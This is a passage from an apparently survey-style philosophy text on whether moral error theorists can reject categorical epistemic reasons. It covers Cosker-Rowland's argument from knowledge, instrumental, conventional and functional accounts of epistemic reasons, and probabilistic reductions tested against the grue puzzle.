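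Côté-Bouchard's doctoral thesis, *Belief's own metaethics?* (2017), defends the position more fully. He compares epistemic standards with etiquette and the law, since the fact that a belief violates an epistemic standard doesn't automatically give anyone a normative reason to conform to it. He argues that epistemic facts lack five features that philosophers commonly ascribe to normative facts, and that the best explanation is that epistemic facts imply norms but are not genuinely normative. If he is right, the collapse argument fails at Premise 3 or earlier, depending on whether we call considerations without robust authority "reasons". This position has an advantage over rejecting only Premise 1, because people keep their justified beliefs as well as their knowledge. But its defenders have to explain away the impression that fossils give everyone a real reason to believe in dinosaurs, whereas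 someone who rejects only Premise 1 can agree that justification would have required such reasons.

### Revising one concept and keeping another

Cosker-Rowland has two answers to the attempt to keep knowledge without reasons. The first is that reliabilists have never really denied Premise 1, but Kornblith plainly has. Many reliabilists who do accept that knowers have justified beliefs mean only that the beliefs come from a reliable process. Justification in that sense may not imply a reason of the sort that Premises 2 and 3 require, so these reliabilists may accept the wording of Premise 1 without accepting the claim the collapse argument needs.

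The second answer is more serious. Error theorists insist that moral concepts involve categorical reasons. When someone proposes that "wrong" could simply mean "likely to cause suffering", error theorists reply that this changes the concept instead of saving morality. Cosker-Rowland sees no justification for rejecting all such revisions and then, to keep knowledge, adopting a revised concept of it that requires no reasons.

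The charge is fair against an error theorist who admits that our concept of knowledge involves reasons and proposes to replace it. Cosker-Rowland's example is someone who analyses all reasons in terms of desires and then says that people can know things even when believing them would serve no one's desires. But Armstrong, Kornblith and Sylvan claim to describe what knowledge has been all along, not to replace the concept. They point out that we already say that dogs, toddlers and people who have forgotten their evidence know things. An error theorist who agrees with them isn't inconsistent, having asked of two concepts whether each involves categorical reasons and reached different answers.

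Whether those answers are right depends partly on how people use the word "know". Crispin Sartwell, who argued that knowledge is simply true belief, described a father who believes, against the evidence, that his son is innocent. If the son turns out to be innocent, Sartwell thought, we would naturally say the father knew it all along. *Is Justification Necessary for Knowledge?* reports that participants in experiments tended to say this about several such people, including some whose evidence pointed the other way. These results weaken the claim that competent speakers always require justification. Taken at face value, though, they would also suggest that knowledge doesn't require reliability, because the father's belief is no more reliable than William's guess. People who say they "just knew" it would rain at the picnic may mean only that they felt sure and turned out to be right.

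Other facts about usage favour Premise 1. It sounds absurd to say that Amy knows where she was yesterday but has no justification for believing it, and a non-normative account has to explain why. The error theorist's best explanation is that nearly everyone believes in reasons. People who believe in reasons will think that Amy's memory gives her one, so they will find it hard to imagine her knowing where she was without having a reason to believe it. If this explanation is right, the absurdity shows that we expect knowledge and reasons to go together, not that knowledge requires reasons.

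Cosker-Rowland also suggests, when answering a different objection, how our ancestors might have come to talk about knowledge. Some ways of forming beliefs were more likely to yield truths, and calling the resulting beliefs "knowledge" helped people cooperate. Cosker-Rowland adds that those beliefs presumably *were* knowledge because they came from processes more likely to yield true ones. This is very close to reliabilism, and it makes no use of reasons. A defender of Premise 1 could reply that such processes produce knowledge only by giving people reasons. But the story explains why the concept was useful without assuming this, and Maya's neighbours would find it just as useful to know which of them could tell the temperature.

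## Whether reasons for belief depend on aims, roles or functions

Someone could reject Premise 3 by explaining reasons for belief in terms of desires, rules or biological functions, none of which raises Mackie's worries. Suppose a letter from a hospital gives a woman strong evidence that her father has cancer. Perhaps the letter is a reason for her to believe this only because she wants the truth, or because the rules of inquiry make it one, or because the function of beliefs is to carry accurate information. If epistemic reasons depend on such things, a moral sceptic can accept them and still hold that people have knowledge.

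### Wanting the truth

Kim accused W. V. Quine of replacing epistemology with a description of how people form beliefs. Quine had already denied this in a reply to the philosopher Morton White, which Wrenn (2006), in *Epistemology as Engineering?*, quotes at length. In that reply, Quine called normative epistemology a branch of engineering, "the technology of truth-seeking". Engineers can say which bridge would hold without knowing whether people ought to cross the river. Similarly, statistics can show a gambler why a run of heads doesn't make tails more likely, and psychology can expose wishful thinking. On this view, "follow the evidence", like "use a stronger cable", is good advice for anyone with the relevant goal because of an ordinary fact about what achieves that goal.

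Wrenn thinks this answers only the simpler objections to Quine. Engineering can show which ways of reaching a goal are better, but it cannot by itself show that the goal is worth having. It may be true that people who want to get the most out of dinner or heroin should have it with friends, but many of us would say that only the diners have a worthwhile goal. A normative sceptic need not mind this limitation, since the sceptic thinks no goal is robustly worth having. But the sceptic does need epistemic reasons to apply to the right people, and many people don't care about the truth on many subjects.

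Kornblith (1993), in *Epistemic normativity*, tried to solve this problem by treating epistemic norms as hypothetical imperatives that nevertheless apply to everyone. McGrath, in *Kornblith on Epistemic Normativity*, says Kornblith's main complaint about Quine's proposal was that it doesn't explain what is good about true belief, since we could just as well define a technology of false belief.

Kornblith's own answer is that truth is useful whatever else a person wants. Someone who wants to be rich and someone who wants to cure malaria both have to work out how to do it. They rely on beliefs about their options and the likely results, and those beliefs depend on many others. True beliefs generally serve this purpose better than false ones. So anyone who has desires and uses beliefs to pursue them has a reason to want beliefs that come from reliable processes, even if they don't care about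 truth for its own sake.

### Ella

Cosker-Rowland, using an argument from Cuneo, gives a counterexample to the view that epistemic reasons come from desires. Ella has only ever wanted peace of mind. She is so fragile that she can be content only if she avoids most people, sticks to very simple tasks and never thinks about upsetting subjects, including her family's health. She manages this all her life. She also knows facts that are extremely good evidence that her father has cancer. Believing that he has it would destroy her peace of mind. On that view, she has no reason at all to believe it. Yet she seems to have at least some reason to, even if the effect on her is a much stronger reason not to.

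Quine's view does no better. Following the evidence would be the way for Ella to reach the truth about her father's health, but that gives her no reason to follow it if she doesn't want the truth, just as nobody has a reason to make a strong cable for a bridge that nobody wants.

Kornblith could reply that even Ella needs the truth about most things. She has to know which conversations upset her and when the neighbours are likely to call, so she has a reason to want a mind that generally forms true beliefs. McGrath doubts that a reason to have a general policy can explain our reasons for particular beliefs. We all have a good reason to make a habit of wearing a seat belt, but this gives a driver only a weak reason to wear one when moving the car from the drive to the quiet street outside, and mild discomfort could outweigh it. Strong evidence, by contrast, gives us a strong reason to believe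 the particular claim it supports. If McGrath thinks his cat is outdoors and then sees it asleep on the bookshelf, he has a powerful reason to change his mind. That reason seems to come from what he sees rather than from the benefits of being generally accurate.

A generally accurate mind may also not suit Ella best. She might do better with one that is accurate about traffic and steep drops but not about her father's health. McGrath thinks it is an empirical question whether people can form beliefs this selectively, as Ella does in the example.

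Steglich-Petersen and Skipper, whose view McGrath also discusses, avoid general policies by starting from particular questions. If you have a reason to have a true belief about whether it will rain, then the stronger your evidence for rain, the stronger your reason to believe that it will. But if Ella has no reason to have a true belief about her father's health, there is no reason for her evidence to strengthen. The view also seems to let desire make up for poor evidence. Someone who badly wants to know whether it will rain but has only weak evidence that it will could have as strong a reason to believe it as someone who hardly cares and has excellent evidence.

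An instrumentalist could accept that Ella has no reason to believe that her father is ill, but this creates a problem for anyone who hopes to use instrumentalism against the collapse argument. Suppose that Ella's defences fail, and she reads a letter from the hospital and believes it. Surely she now knows that her father has cancer, which is why she is so distressed. But if the letter gives her no reason to believe it, Premises 1 and 2 imply that she doesn't know it. To hold that she does, the instrumentalist would also have to reject one of those premises, and someone who can do that doesn't need an instrumental account of reasons to keep knowledge.

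### The rules of a club

Rules avoid this problem, because they apply even to people who don't care about them. Hazlett's *Expressivism and Convention-Relativism about Epistemic Discourse* compares epistemic criticism to criticism by the rules of a club. On his view, to say that Ella ought to believe the letter is to say how believing it rates by a certain standard, roughly accuracy. Her wish for peace of mind doesn't affect the rating, just as wanting to win doesn't make an illegal chess move legal.

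Hazlett borrows two examples from Ernest Sosa. People in the coffee business assess beans, machines and baristas by how much they contribute to delicious coffee, and someone could make the same assessments without thinking that delicious coffee matters. A firearms expert who has come to abhor guns may still be the best judge of which guns are excellent. On Hazlett's view, epistemic evaluation likewise measures beliefs by their accuracy and leaves open whether accuracy is worth having. His evidence is that we can agree that a belief is epistemically bad and still wonder whether anything is really wrong with holding it. In *Against Irreducibility-Parity*, Cowie similarly compares epistemic judgements to judgements within games, etiquette, fashion and the law.

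Cosker-Rowland's objection to the comparison with fashion was that evidence supports a belief whatever the community thinks. Hazlett's view is less vulnerable to this than it looks. He thinks that convention settles which standard the word "epistemic" refers to, and because the word is a technical term, the relevant convention is philosophers' usage. Similarly, convention settles how long a metre is without settling how tall anyone is. If a community stopped caring about accuracy, its members would stop assessing beliefs for it, but the letter would still support the belief that Ella's father is ill.

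It is harder to see why the rules of a club should give Ella a reason to believe anything. A club can have rules about anything, and its members can resign. Richard Feldman suggested that epistemic requirements belong to a role we all have. On his view, just as teachers ought to explain things clearly, anyone who forms beliefs ought to do so properly, by following the evidence. Simion, in *Naturalised Epistemic Oughts*, objects that being a mafia boss is a role too, and its requirements seem to have no real authority and would not gain any if the boss were unable to resign.

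A defender of a conventional view can accept this. Such a view explains why epistemic reasons hold regardless of what people want, but on this view they lack robust authority. The view defeats the collapse argument if knowledge requires only reasons of this kind. Hazlett does not apply his account to knowledge, partly because some claims about what people know don't even seem normative.

### Olson's earlier view

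Jonas Olson's position is hard to classify, partly because it has changed. In *Error theory and reasons for belief*, Olson (2011) asked whether reasons for belief are as queer as moral reasons, and how bad it would be to do without them. There and in a 2014 book, he rejected irreducible reasons of both kinds but accepted reasons relative to a goal or to a standard of correctness. For example, Lionel Messi has a reason not to handle the ball, because the rules of football forbid it. Olson used this idea to answer Cuneo's charge that epistemic error theory is toothless. He said that there is no categorical reason to believe the theory, but that anyone who wants to believe the truth has a reason to believe it.

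In *Reasons for Belief*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of the volume that contains the 2011 chapter, the reviewer accuses Olson of "sugar coating" his view. The reviewer argues that when Olson says people who want the truth have a reason to believe the error theory, he can mean only that they won't get what they want unless they believe it. A consistent error theorist will add that there is nothing sensible about wanting the truth, or about taking steps to get what one wants. The reviewer also doubts Olson's suggestion that people have certain reasons simply because they are believers, since it may be impossible to say what a believer is without mentioning the norms that govern belief.

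Commentators disagree about whether Olson's earlier view was an epistemic error theory. The reviewer reads the chapter as a defence of one, and Cosker-Rowland lists Olson among the error theorists who deny that there are epistemic reasons. Hazlett says the theory has no explicit defenders and that Olson only criticised its critics. In *The Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument*, Zhou and Borchert read Olson as holding that epistemic reasons still exist, because they reduce to something else.

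Much of this disagreement is about what counts as an "epistemic reason". If our concept of an epistemic reason requires irreducible authority, then Olson denied that there are any and offered substitutes, which it is doubtful would satisfy Premise 2. If the concept doesn't require such authority, he kept epistemic reasons and rejected only a philosophical theory of them.

### What beliefs are for

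In 2018 Olson took a clearer position and denied that epistemic reasons are irreducible in the way moral reasons would have to be. He now explained them through the function of belief, which is to help people navigate and explain the world by giving them largely correct information. Evidence is a reason to believe something if a belief based on it would, to that extent, be working as beliefs should. This "should" is like the one in "hearts should pump blood", which doesn't imply that anyone has a robust reason to keep a heart beating.

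The functional view gives a better verdict on Ella than the instrumental view does. Whatever she wants, her capacity to form beliefs has the same function as everyone else's, and it is not working properly when she blocks out what the letter says.

Simion explains in more detail where such functions come from. On her account, a type of thing has the function of producing a certain effect if three conditions hold:

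- Things of that type produced the effect in the past.
- The effect benefited the organism or its ancestors.
- This benefit helps to explain why things of that type still exist.

We have hearts partly because pumping blood kept our ancestors alive. A heart works properly if it beats in a way that reliably circulates blood in normal conditions, which means between 40 and 100 times a minute. Similarly, our ancestors' cognitive capacities gave them knowledge of where to find food and when predators were near, which helps explain why we have those capacities. Simion concludes that their main epistemic function is to produce knowledge. She has since extended the claim to the whole practice of inquiry. On her view, a belief is justified, at least in the absence of contrary considerations, if it comes from such a capacity working properly.

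Cognitive capacities can malfunction by using the wrong inputs, such as wishes, or by failing to take in evidence that is easily available. In an example Simion takes from Kornblith, a young physicist is so eager for praise that he doesn't hear a colleague's devastating objection to his paper. His belief in his results is no longer justified. We can explain this without supposing that he wanted the truth or had agreed to any rules.

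Even if the physicist is malfunctioning, he may not have a reason to change his mind. Simion raises this worry herself with the example of the mafia, whose practices may persist because they achieve what the mafia values, such as efficient killing. On her account, those practices would then have functions and norms. She answers that these norms have force only within the mafia, because the mafia as a whole is not valuable. This is a problem for a normative sceptic who wants to borrow her account, because it suggests that functional norms get any wider authority from the value of what they serve, and the sceptic does not believe in robust value. The sceptic can still call the physicist's belief unjustified in the sense that it comes from a malfunction, but cannot say that he has a more authoritative reason to abandon it than a mafioso has to kill efficiently.

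Simion doesn't think epistemic norms need to be categorical in the way moral norms are. On her account, knowledge can also exist before any of these norms do, since our ancestors' capacities acquired their function by producing knowledge. A normative sceptic who accepts this history has no obvious need for robustly normative reasons to explain how people know things.

### Whether these reasons are still reasons

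Zhou and Borchert argue that attempts to reduce epistemic reasons make them "evaporate". They start with the hypothetical reasons that most moral sceptics accept. If you want to pass a logic exam tomorrow, you have a reason to read the textbook tonight, however much you also want to watch television. Zhou and Borchert infer that the force of this reason comes from a relation of favouring between your goal and reading the book, not from your desires. They think this relation is irreducibly normative. If they are right, even hypothetical reasons contain the irreducible normativity that the sceptic objects to.

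A follower of Quine would say that the relation is just that reading the book makes you more likely to pass. Zhou and Borchert reply that this leaves no room for practical irrationality. If you don't read the book, you either don't want to pass, want something else more, or don't appreciate that reading it would help. None of these is what we normally mean by calling someone irrational.

This list seems incomplete. You might want to pass more than you want to watch television, know that reading would help, and watch television anyway. A reductionist can say that you went wrong by knowingly frustrating your strongest desire. The reductionist can't add that you violated a requirement with robust authority, but normative sceptics don't believe there are any. Even Cosker-Rowland, who rejects moral error theory, assumes that an analysis of hypothetical reasons in terms of desires, aims or roles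 fits our ordinary understanding of them. *Prudential Parity Objections to the Moral Error Theory* also rejects the complaint that error theorists have no account of why hypothetical reasons are normative.

A related argument is that hypothetical norms of any kind require categorical epistemic ones. According to *Hypothetical and Categorical Epistemic Normativity*, this argument rests on the false assumption that people can have justified beliefs only if epistemic norms bind them. A belief might meet a standard that binds nobody, as Graham's printed page does.

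Zhou and Borchert object to rules that merely promote truth, because they think a belief can come from a process that leads to the truth and still be unjustified. In their example, friends at a party ask a Ouija board ordinary questions, and it gets a lot of them wrong. Then it gives them lottery numbers. Anyone who bought a ticket with those numbers and believed that it would win would be irrational, and Zhou and Borchert think this would be so even if the board had a magical connection to the winning numbers. They cite Cohen's demon as the opposite case, in which unreliable processes produce justified beliefs.

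The board resembles Norman's clairvoyance, and some reliabilists would reject the verdict about both. But even if the verdict is correct, it counts only against very simple rules. The friends have just watched the board make mistakes. A rule that told them to trust a source only as far as their evidence supports its reliability would tell them to ignore the lottery numbers, and it could still have no more authority than the rules of chess. (Whether evidential support is itself an ordinary natural fact is a further question.)

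Zhou and Borchert also doubt that anyone can say what the goal of belief is. One proposal is that the goal is the best possible ratio of true beliefs to false ones. Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, argues that theories which start from valuable goals tend to permit implausible trade-offs, in epistemology as in ethics. Suppose a botanist can get funding for a huge survey only if she sincerely believes, against the evidence, that her sponsor's fertiliser works. That false belief would bring her thousands of true ones, but this is not an epistemic reason to hold it. If the goal is only to avoid false beliefs, the safest policy is to believe nothing, and if it is only to gain true ones, we have an epistemic reason to breathe, since staying alive lets us learn more.

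This is a good objection to theories on which we should believe whatever best promotes some goal. Zhou and Borchert direct it at Olson's 2018 account and accept that other accounts might escape it. Simion's seems to. A heart does not work better by stopping for a minute, even if this would let it beat more times in total. The norms for hearts come from the way they normally circulate blood, and on her account the norms for belief come from the way our capacities normally produce knowledge, which involves responding to evidence. The botanist's belief would come from a malfunction, however many truths it led to.

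### Whether functions would rescue morality too

If functions can explain reasons for belief, perhaps they can explain moral reasons as well. David Copp, a moral realist, thinks that human beings face certain general problems, and that each calls for a system of norms that would help us cope with it. On his view, morality is the system that addresses the problem of living together. Zhou and Borchert find this account no less plausible than Olson's account of belief, so they ask why Olson accepts functional reasons for belief but an error theory about morality.

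Olson anticipated a version of this question, arguing that the function of moral judgements might bear on which moral judgements to make but would not give us moral reasons to act. That may be true of moral judgements, but Copp gives a function to moral norms, which are mostly about action. For example, a norm of keeping promises helps people cooperate by getting them to keep their promises.

A moral error theorist could answer that Copp's norms lack the authority we take morality to have. Olson argued this way against Stephen Finlay, who thinks that moral claims are relative to ends. It is bad manners to eat peas with a spoon and wrong to cheat on your taxes, but the claim about taxes has much more force. You can dismiss the criticism about peas if you don't care about manners, but you can't dismiss the one about taxes so easily by not caring about morality. Olson thought the best explanation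 is that moral claims are about irreducibly normative reasons. But Ramon Das has pointed out that this argument applies equally well to claims about belief. If someone tells you that it is irrational to believe that Tony Blair is an alien, you can't escape the criticism by saying that you don't care about evidence. So by Olson's own method, epistemic claims also seem to be about irreducibly normative reasons.

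This makes it hard to combine moral error theory with a functional account of reasons for belief, but Copp's account does not support Premise 3. If functions explain both moral and epistemic reasons, the collapse argument fails because neither kind of reason needs to be categorical. The sceptic would keep knowledge but have to give up the claim that nothing is morally wrong.

Khuramy and Schulz (2025), in *No Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument*, respond to recent objections like these to one way of rejecting the parity argument. They conclude that the objections will do little to persuade people who do not already believe in categorical normativity, and that the parity argument therefore loses the force it was supposed to have. This is a fair answer to the logic exam case, which troubles only those who think that a hypothetical reason must be more than a desire and a fact about how to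 satisfy it. It also helps with the Ouija board case, because someone who rejects categorical reasons can still say that the friends would be breaking a rule of good inquiry. It does not settle what the goal of belief is, which anyone who explains epistemic reasons through a goal has to address. Nor does it answer Copp's objection, which does not require a belief in categorical reasons, since on Copp's account moral claims can be true without them.

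## Whether reasons for belief are only facts about evidence

Copp's objection works because morality could have a function just as belief does. Another way to deny Premise 3 doesn't appeal to functions or to anyone's aims. On this proposal, epistemic reasons are facts about evidence, which are facts about probability. So the letter from the hospital is a reason to believe that Ella's father has cancer simply because it makes this much more probable.

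This explains why Ella's wish for peace of mind makes no difference, since it doesn't affect how probable the letter makes the diagnosis. Epistemic reasons would be categorical, but they would also be facts of the kind that statisticians study, which need not have any authority over what anyone believes. Premise 3, that epistemic reasons are both categorical and robustly normative, would therefore be false.

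Cosker-Rowland thinks this is the most promising way to keep epistemic reasons while rejecting moral ones. It suits error theorists who, like Streumer, object only to *irreducibly* normative properties. They accept the rules of fashion because those reduce to sociological facts about practices and conventions. They could accept reasons for belief on the same grounds if those reduced to probabilities.

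### Open and closed questions

G. E. Moore's open-question argument is a test for definitions of moral words. If "good" meant "pleasant", then "it's pleasant, but is it good?" would be as silly as "he's a bachelor, but is he unmarried?" It isn't silly, so Moore concluded that the words differ in meaning. Chris Heathwood puts the test in terms of contradiction. Someone who says "visiting her would cause some pleasure, but there is no moral reason to visit her" may be wrong, but isn't contradicting themselves. So "there is a moral reason to visit her" doesn't mean "visiting her would cause some pleasure".

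In 2009 Heathwood argued that epistemic reasons differ from moral reasons. Heathwood thinks that claims such as "the dark clouds make rain more likely, but they are no reason to believe that it will rain" seem incoherent, while even obviously false moral claims such as "suffering is intrinsically good" do not. If so, Moore's test counts against defining moral reasons in natural terms but not against defining epistemic reasons as facts that raise probabilities.

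In a later essay, Heathwood accepts irreducible moral facts and does not welcome the conclusion that Cuneo's defence of them fails. Heathwood didn't devise this argument to rescue moral scepticism. Other philosophers disagree about whether the epistemic question is closed. Daniel Greco argued in 2015 that it is as open as the moral one. *Epistemological closed questions* replies that claims linking natural facts to epistemic ones do produce closed questions.

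### The office and the pills

There are two simple ways to define epistemic reasons in terms of probability:

- Being an epistemic reason to believe p is the same thing as raising the probability of p.
- Being an epistemic reason to believe p is the same thing as being a fact given which p is highly probable.

Cosker-Rowland has a counterexample to each. Suppose a healthy woman goes to her office on half of all days, and has a one in ten million chance of dying there each day she goes. Before we know where she is today, the chance that she will die in her office is one in twenty million. When we learn that she has gone in, the chance doubles. According to the first definition, her being in the office is therefore a reason to believe that she will die there today. That seems wrong, since she may well be safer there than anywhere else.

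Changing what "probability" means doesn't help. Her being in the office raises the probability whether that means the confidence a rational person would have, how often something happens, or how strongly a situation tends to produce it.

The second definition avoids this problem, because one in ten million is not a high probability. But suppose a man has regularly taken his wife's birth control pills for a year. Given that he has taken them, it is practically certain that he isn't pregnant. Yet his taking them is no reason to believe it, because it would have been just as certain if he hadn't.

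Each definition gives the right answer in the other's difficult case, but combining them, so that a reason must raise the probability of a claim to more than 50 per cent, would exclude ordinary weak evidence. If a footprint raises the probability that the butler is guilty from 5 to 20 per cent, it is some reason to believe he is guilty, though not nearly enough.

The better defence is to keep the first definition and accept that being in the office is a reason, but an extremely weak one, since it adds one in twenty million to the probability. Schroeder has argued that there are extremely weak reasons for action, and that we tend to deny they are reasons because mentioning a reason suggests it is worth considering. The same could be true of reasons for belief. Cosker-Rowland answers that, even if this is right, people who deny that being in the office is a reason are mistaken but do not contradict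 themselves, so the question is as open as Moore's.

This answer is enough against Heathwood's use of the test, but the test itself is not very reliable. Philosophers can disagree about whether knowledge is justified true belief without contradicting themselves, and one side may still be right about what "knowledge" means. Cosker-Rowland claims only that the open-question argument works equally well against both kinds of definition, not that it refutes either. The answer therefore doesn't weaken the position of a reductionist who never trusted the test.

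### Twin Earth

A reductionist could also stop making claims about meaning. People who denied that water is H2O were wrong, but they weren't contradicting themselves. Synthetic naturalists take a similar view of moral reasons. On one version, "moral reason" refers to whatever natural property regulates our use of the phrase.

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons object to this view with a thought experiment. Suppose that facts about pleasure regulate our use of "moral reason", so we say that there is no moral reason to keep a promise if keeping it would make nobody happy. On Twin Earth, a planet otherwise just like ours, other facts regulate the phrase, and people say that there is always a moral reason to keep a promise. We seem to disagree with them. But according to synthetic naturalism, they are talking about a different property, and both groups are right. The two groups would be like an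 American and a Briton who give different answers about whether football players may carry the ball because they mean different games.

Cosker-Rowland's epistemic version replaces pleasure with probability. Suppose we call something a reason to believe a claim whenever it raises the claim's probability, while people on Twin Earth do so only when it makes the claim highly probable. We say the woman's presence in her office is a reason to believe that she will die there today, and they say it isn't. Again we seem to disagree with them, but a synthetic naturalist has to say that we don't.

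I'm inclined to say that we and they just use "reason" differently in this case. Another of Cosker-Rowland's examples is more convincing. Jane has a reliable power of clairvoyance but also has a huge amount of evidence that clairvoyance is impossible. Her clairvoyance leads her to believe that the President is in Cuba. People on Twin Earth call this belief reasonable because her power is reliable, while we call it unreasonable because it goes against her evidence. It would be strange to tell them that there is nothing to argue about.

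This may show only that we and they favour different ways of forming beliefs, just as two people can disagree about where to have dinner without disagreeing about any fact. But a synthetic naturalist could say the same about moral disagreement, and the moral error theorist needs the epistemic and moral cases to differ. Cosker-Rowland concludes that error theorists must show why epistemic reasons are easier to reduce than moral ones, and wrote in 2013 that they had not yet tried to do so.

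### Green and grue

Heathwood's argument seems to force anyone who believes in irreducible moral facts to give up either the open-question argument or Cuneo's argument from epistemic facts to moral ones. In *Defending the Moral/Epistemic Parity*, Cuneo and Christos Kyriacou answer that there is no need to choose, because epistemic concepts are considerably harder to analyse in descriptive terms than Heathwood thinks.

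Nelson Goodman's puzzle shows how hard it can be to say what our evidence supports. Call something "grue" if it is green and first examined before 2030, or blue and not examined before 2030. Every emerald examined so far is green, so they are all grue too. We take these emeralds as a reason to expect that emeralds first examined in 2030 or later will be green. Why aren't they equally a reason to expect that those emeralds will be grue, and therefore blue?

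Let E be the fact that all the emeralds examined so far have been green. Bayes' theorem says that the probability of a hypothesis H given E is

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E).

The hypothesis that all emeralds are green and the hypothesis that they are all grue both imply E. P(E | H) is therefore 1 for each, and conditioning on E multiplies both probabilities by 1 / P(E). Suppose that the green hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.2, the grue hypothesis with 0.0001, and E with 0.4. Given E, the probabilities of the two hypotheses rise to 0.5 and 0.00025. The green hypothesis was 2,000 times as probable as the grue hypothesis before anyone looked at an emerald, and E does not change that ratio.

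The evidence therefore favours green over grue only if the starting probabilities do, and the reductionist has to say what makes those correct:

- They could be whatever confidence a person happens to have. But then someone who starts out strongly favouring grue has as good a reason to expect blue emeralds as we have to expect green ones.
- They could depend on how often predictions of each kind have come true. Grue-like predictions with dates that have already passed did fail. But to conclude that the next one will fail too, we have to assume that the future will resemble the past in the ordinary way and not in a grue-like way.
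- They could be the probabilities that a reasonable person would start with. But then the analysis explains reasons in terms of reasonableness, so it doesn't reduce them to anything non-normative.

Someone in a 2025 online debate about moral objectivity tried to avoid the problem by saying that epistemic norms, unlike moral ones, have a built-in goal of representing the world accurately. The opponent answered that this goal doesn't determine whether we should expect green or grue emeralds. Even if the emeralds found after 2030 turn out to be blue, it was reasonable in 2025 to expect green ones.

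The demon that makes all our perception unreliable is also a problem for explaining reasons by objective probabilities. Glüer and Wikforss point out in *Reasons for Belief and Normativity* that if it merely looks to the demon's victim as if there is beer in the fridge, this doesn't make it objectively more probable that there is any. Yet the victim seems to have the same reasons as someone looking into a real fridge. A reductionist can explain this by switching to subjective probabilities, but then cannot object to the person who expects grue emeralds.

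According to *Good News for Moral Error Theorists*, Heathwood answers the worry that probability is itself normative by arguing that probability explains reasonable confidence, not the other way round. Wet streets make it reasonable to be more confident that it rained last night because they make it more probable that it did. This sounds right for streets, because we know a great deal about how they get wet. The claim is much less obvious for the starting probabilities for green and grue, which we need before we can learn anything from experience.

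The grue example doesn't prove that evidence is normative. A reductionist could say that green things really resemble one another in a way that grue things don't, and that "evidence" just refers to a kind of probability that favours real resemblances. Someone who thinks epistemic reasons have authority would then have to explain why people ought to follow that kind of probability and not another. A normative sceptic doesn't have to explain this, because the sceptic denies that anyone ought to follow any kind.

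### Cowie's dilemma

In *Good News for Moral Error Theorists*, Cowie argues that error theorists are safe from companions in guilt arguments whether or not epistemic reasons are relations of evidential support. By evidential support he means that one thing raises the probability of another, given some background information. Companions in guilt arguments need both the parity premise and the claim that there are categorical epistemic reasons, and Cowie thinks nobody can successfully defend both.

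If epistemic reasons are something more than evidential support, an error theorist can accept that there is plenty of evidence but deny that it gives anyone a categorical reason. Cowie applies this to Cosker-Rowland's argument from knowledge. The justification that knowledge requires could be evidence or a categorical reason. The error theorist will say that it is evidence, that we have evidence for many of our beliefs, and that we therefore know things. Cowie admits that we may have to revise how we ordinarily think about knowledge somewhat, but he considers this a minor drawback for a moral error theorist.

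Suppose that epistemic reasons are nothing more than evidential support. Anyone who accepts that there is evidence then has to accept that there are epistemic reasons. But these reasons reduce to facts about probability, so they lack the feature that made moral reasons suspicious. Moral reasons don't reduce in the same way, Cowie explains, because the most plausible reduction of reasons for action is to facts about what people desire and how to get it, and categorical reasons by definition don't depend on desires. This problem doesn't arise for reasons for belief, because probability doesn't depend on desires either.

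Someone might object that probabilities are as strange as moral facts. Cowie replies that science clearly cannot do without probabilities, and that the usual arguments against moral facts don't apply to probabilities. One such argument is that a demand requires someone who makes it, but probabilities don't involve demands.

It is harder to say why moral reasons can't reduce to natural facts of some other kind, if categorical reasons for belief can. Cowie sketches three possible explanations:

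- People act only if they have a relevant desire, but they can form beliefs without one. If a reason must be able to motivate us, a reason for action can't be independent of our desires, though a reason for belief can.
- Belief aims at truth. A belief has gone right as a belief if it represents the world accurately, and this might explain why there are reasons for belief. A desire has gone right as a desire if it is satisfied, which doesn't obviously give anyone a moral reason.
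- We might reduce a concept by listing the obvious truths about it and finding the natural property that fits them. Even well-informed people may never agree on such a list for morality.

Cowie accepts that the explanation from the aim of belief needs a lot of work. The explanation from motivation relies on a disputed view of reasons, and anyone who holds that view can already argue against categorical moral reasons without mentioning belief.

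*The Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* objects that Cowie's argument also weakens the error theorist's motive for denying categorical normativity. This seems right if epistemic reasons are evidential support. The error theorist then needs a new argument against moral reasons, just as Alice needed a new argument against ghouls once she accepted ghosts. That argument has to rest on the claim that moral reasons are irreducible, so it needs something like the three arguments Cowie sketches.

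If epistemic reasons are more than evidential support, Cowie's conclusion is also weaker than it sounds. He shows that an error theorist can consistently deny that epistemic reasons exist, but not that the denial is correct. Someone who was already sure that a departure board gives travellers a reason to believe what it says can keep that view and still infer from it that there are categorical reasons.

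### One relation or two

In *Rescuing Companions in Guilt Arguments*, Cosker-Rowland (2015) answers an earlier argument by Cowie that relied on special features of epistemic reasons, such as that it is self-defeating to deny them. The answer also bears on the later dilemma, because it defends the idea that facts stand in the same relation to the beliefs they favour as to the acts they favour.

Part of the evidence is linguistic. We can say "that she is drowning is a reason to believe that she needs help and to help her", using "reason" once for both the belief and the act. If being a reason for belief and being a reason for action were fundamentally different relations, "reason" would be ambiguous in the way that "bank" is, and we couldn't use it this way, just as we can't use "bank" once to mean both a riverside and a place that keeps money.

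If the relation is the same and there are epistemic reasons, accepting moral reasons adds only more instances of a kind of thing we already accept. Cosker-Rowland thinks the only remaining objection would be that a theory should posit as few instances as possible, and that this objection is weak compared with the drawback of saying that all our moral talk is mistaken.

Cosker-Rowland illustrates this with a parent who has just returned from a remote island and asks their very young daughter about it. The daughter knows how many people live there (246), when they got the internet and what their favourite dish is (passion fruit yoghurt). Suppose the parent somehow knows that nothing explains her success. That is very strange, but the parent should no longer be confident that she will get the next question about the island wrong. The parent should still be very sceptical of fortune-tellers and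 faith healers, because their powers would be a different kind of thing. Cosker-Rowland thinks that moral reasons are like the next question about the island.

Cowie's three sketches imply that they are more like the faith healer, so the comparison depends on whether there is only one relation. The argument from language gives limited support to the claim that there is. We can say "the position on the board is a reason to move the bishop and to expect a draw", but a reason to move the bishop has only whatever authority winning at chess has. The word "reason" may cover everything that counts in favour of something by some standard, including standards with no authority.

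Cosker-Rowland has a further reply to anyone who reduces epistemic reasons to probabilities. If moral reasons are the same relation as epistemic reasons, they must also reduce to natural facts, and so are not metaphysically strange. This would defeat the argument for moral error theory, but it would also remove the support for Premise 3. In the 2015 paper, Cosker-Rowland could assume that epistemic reasons are no easier to reduce than moral ones, because Cowie had granted this for the sake of argument. Cowie no longer grants it in *Good News for Moral Error Theorists*.

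### Whether evidence has any authority

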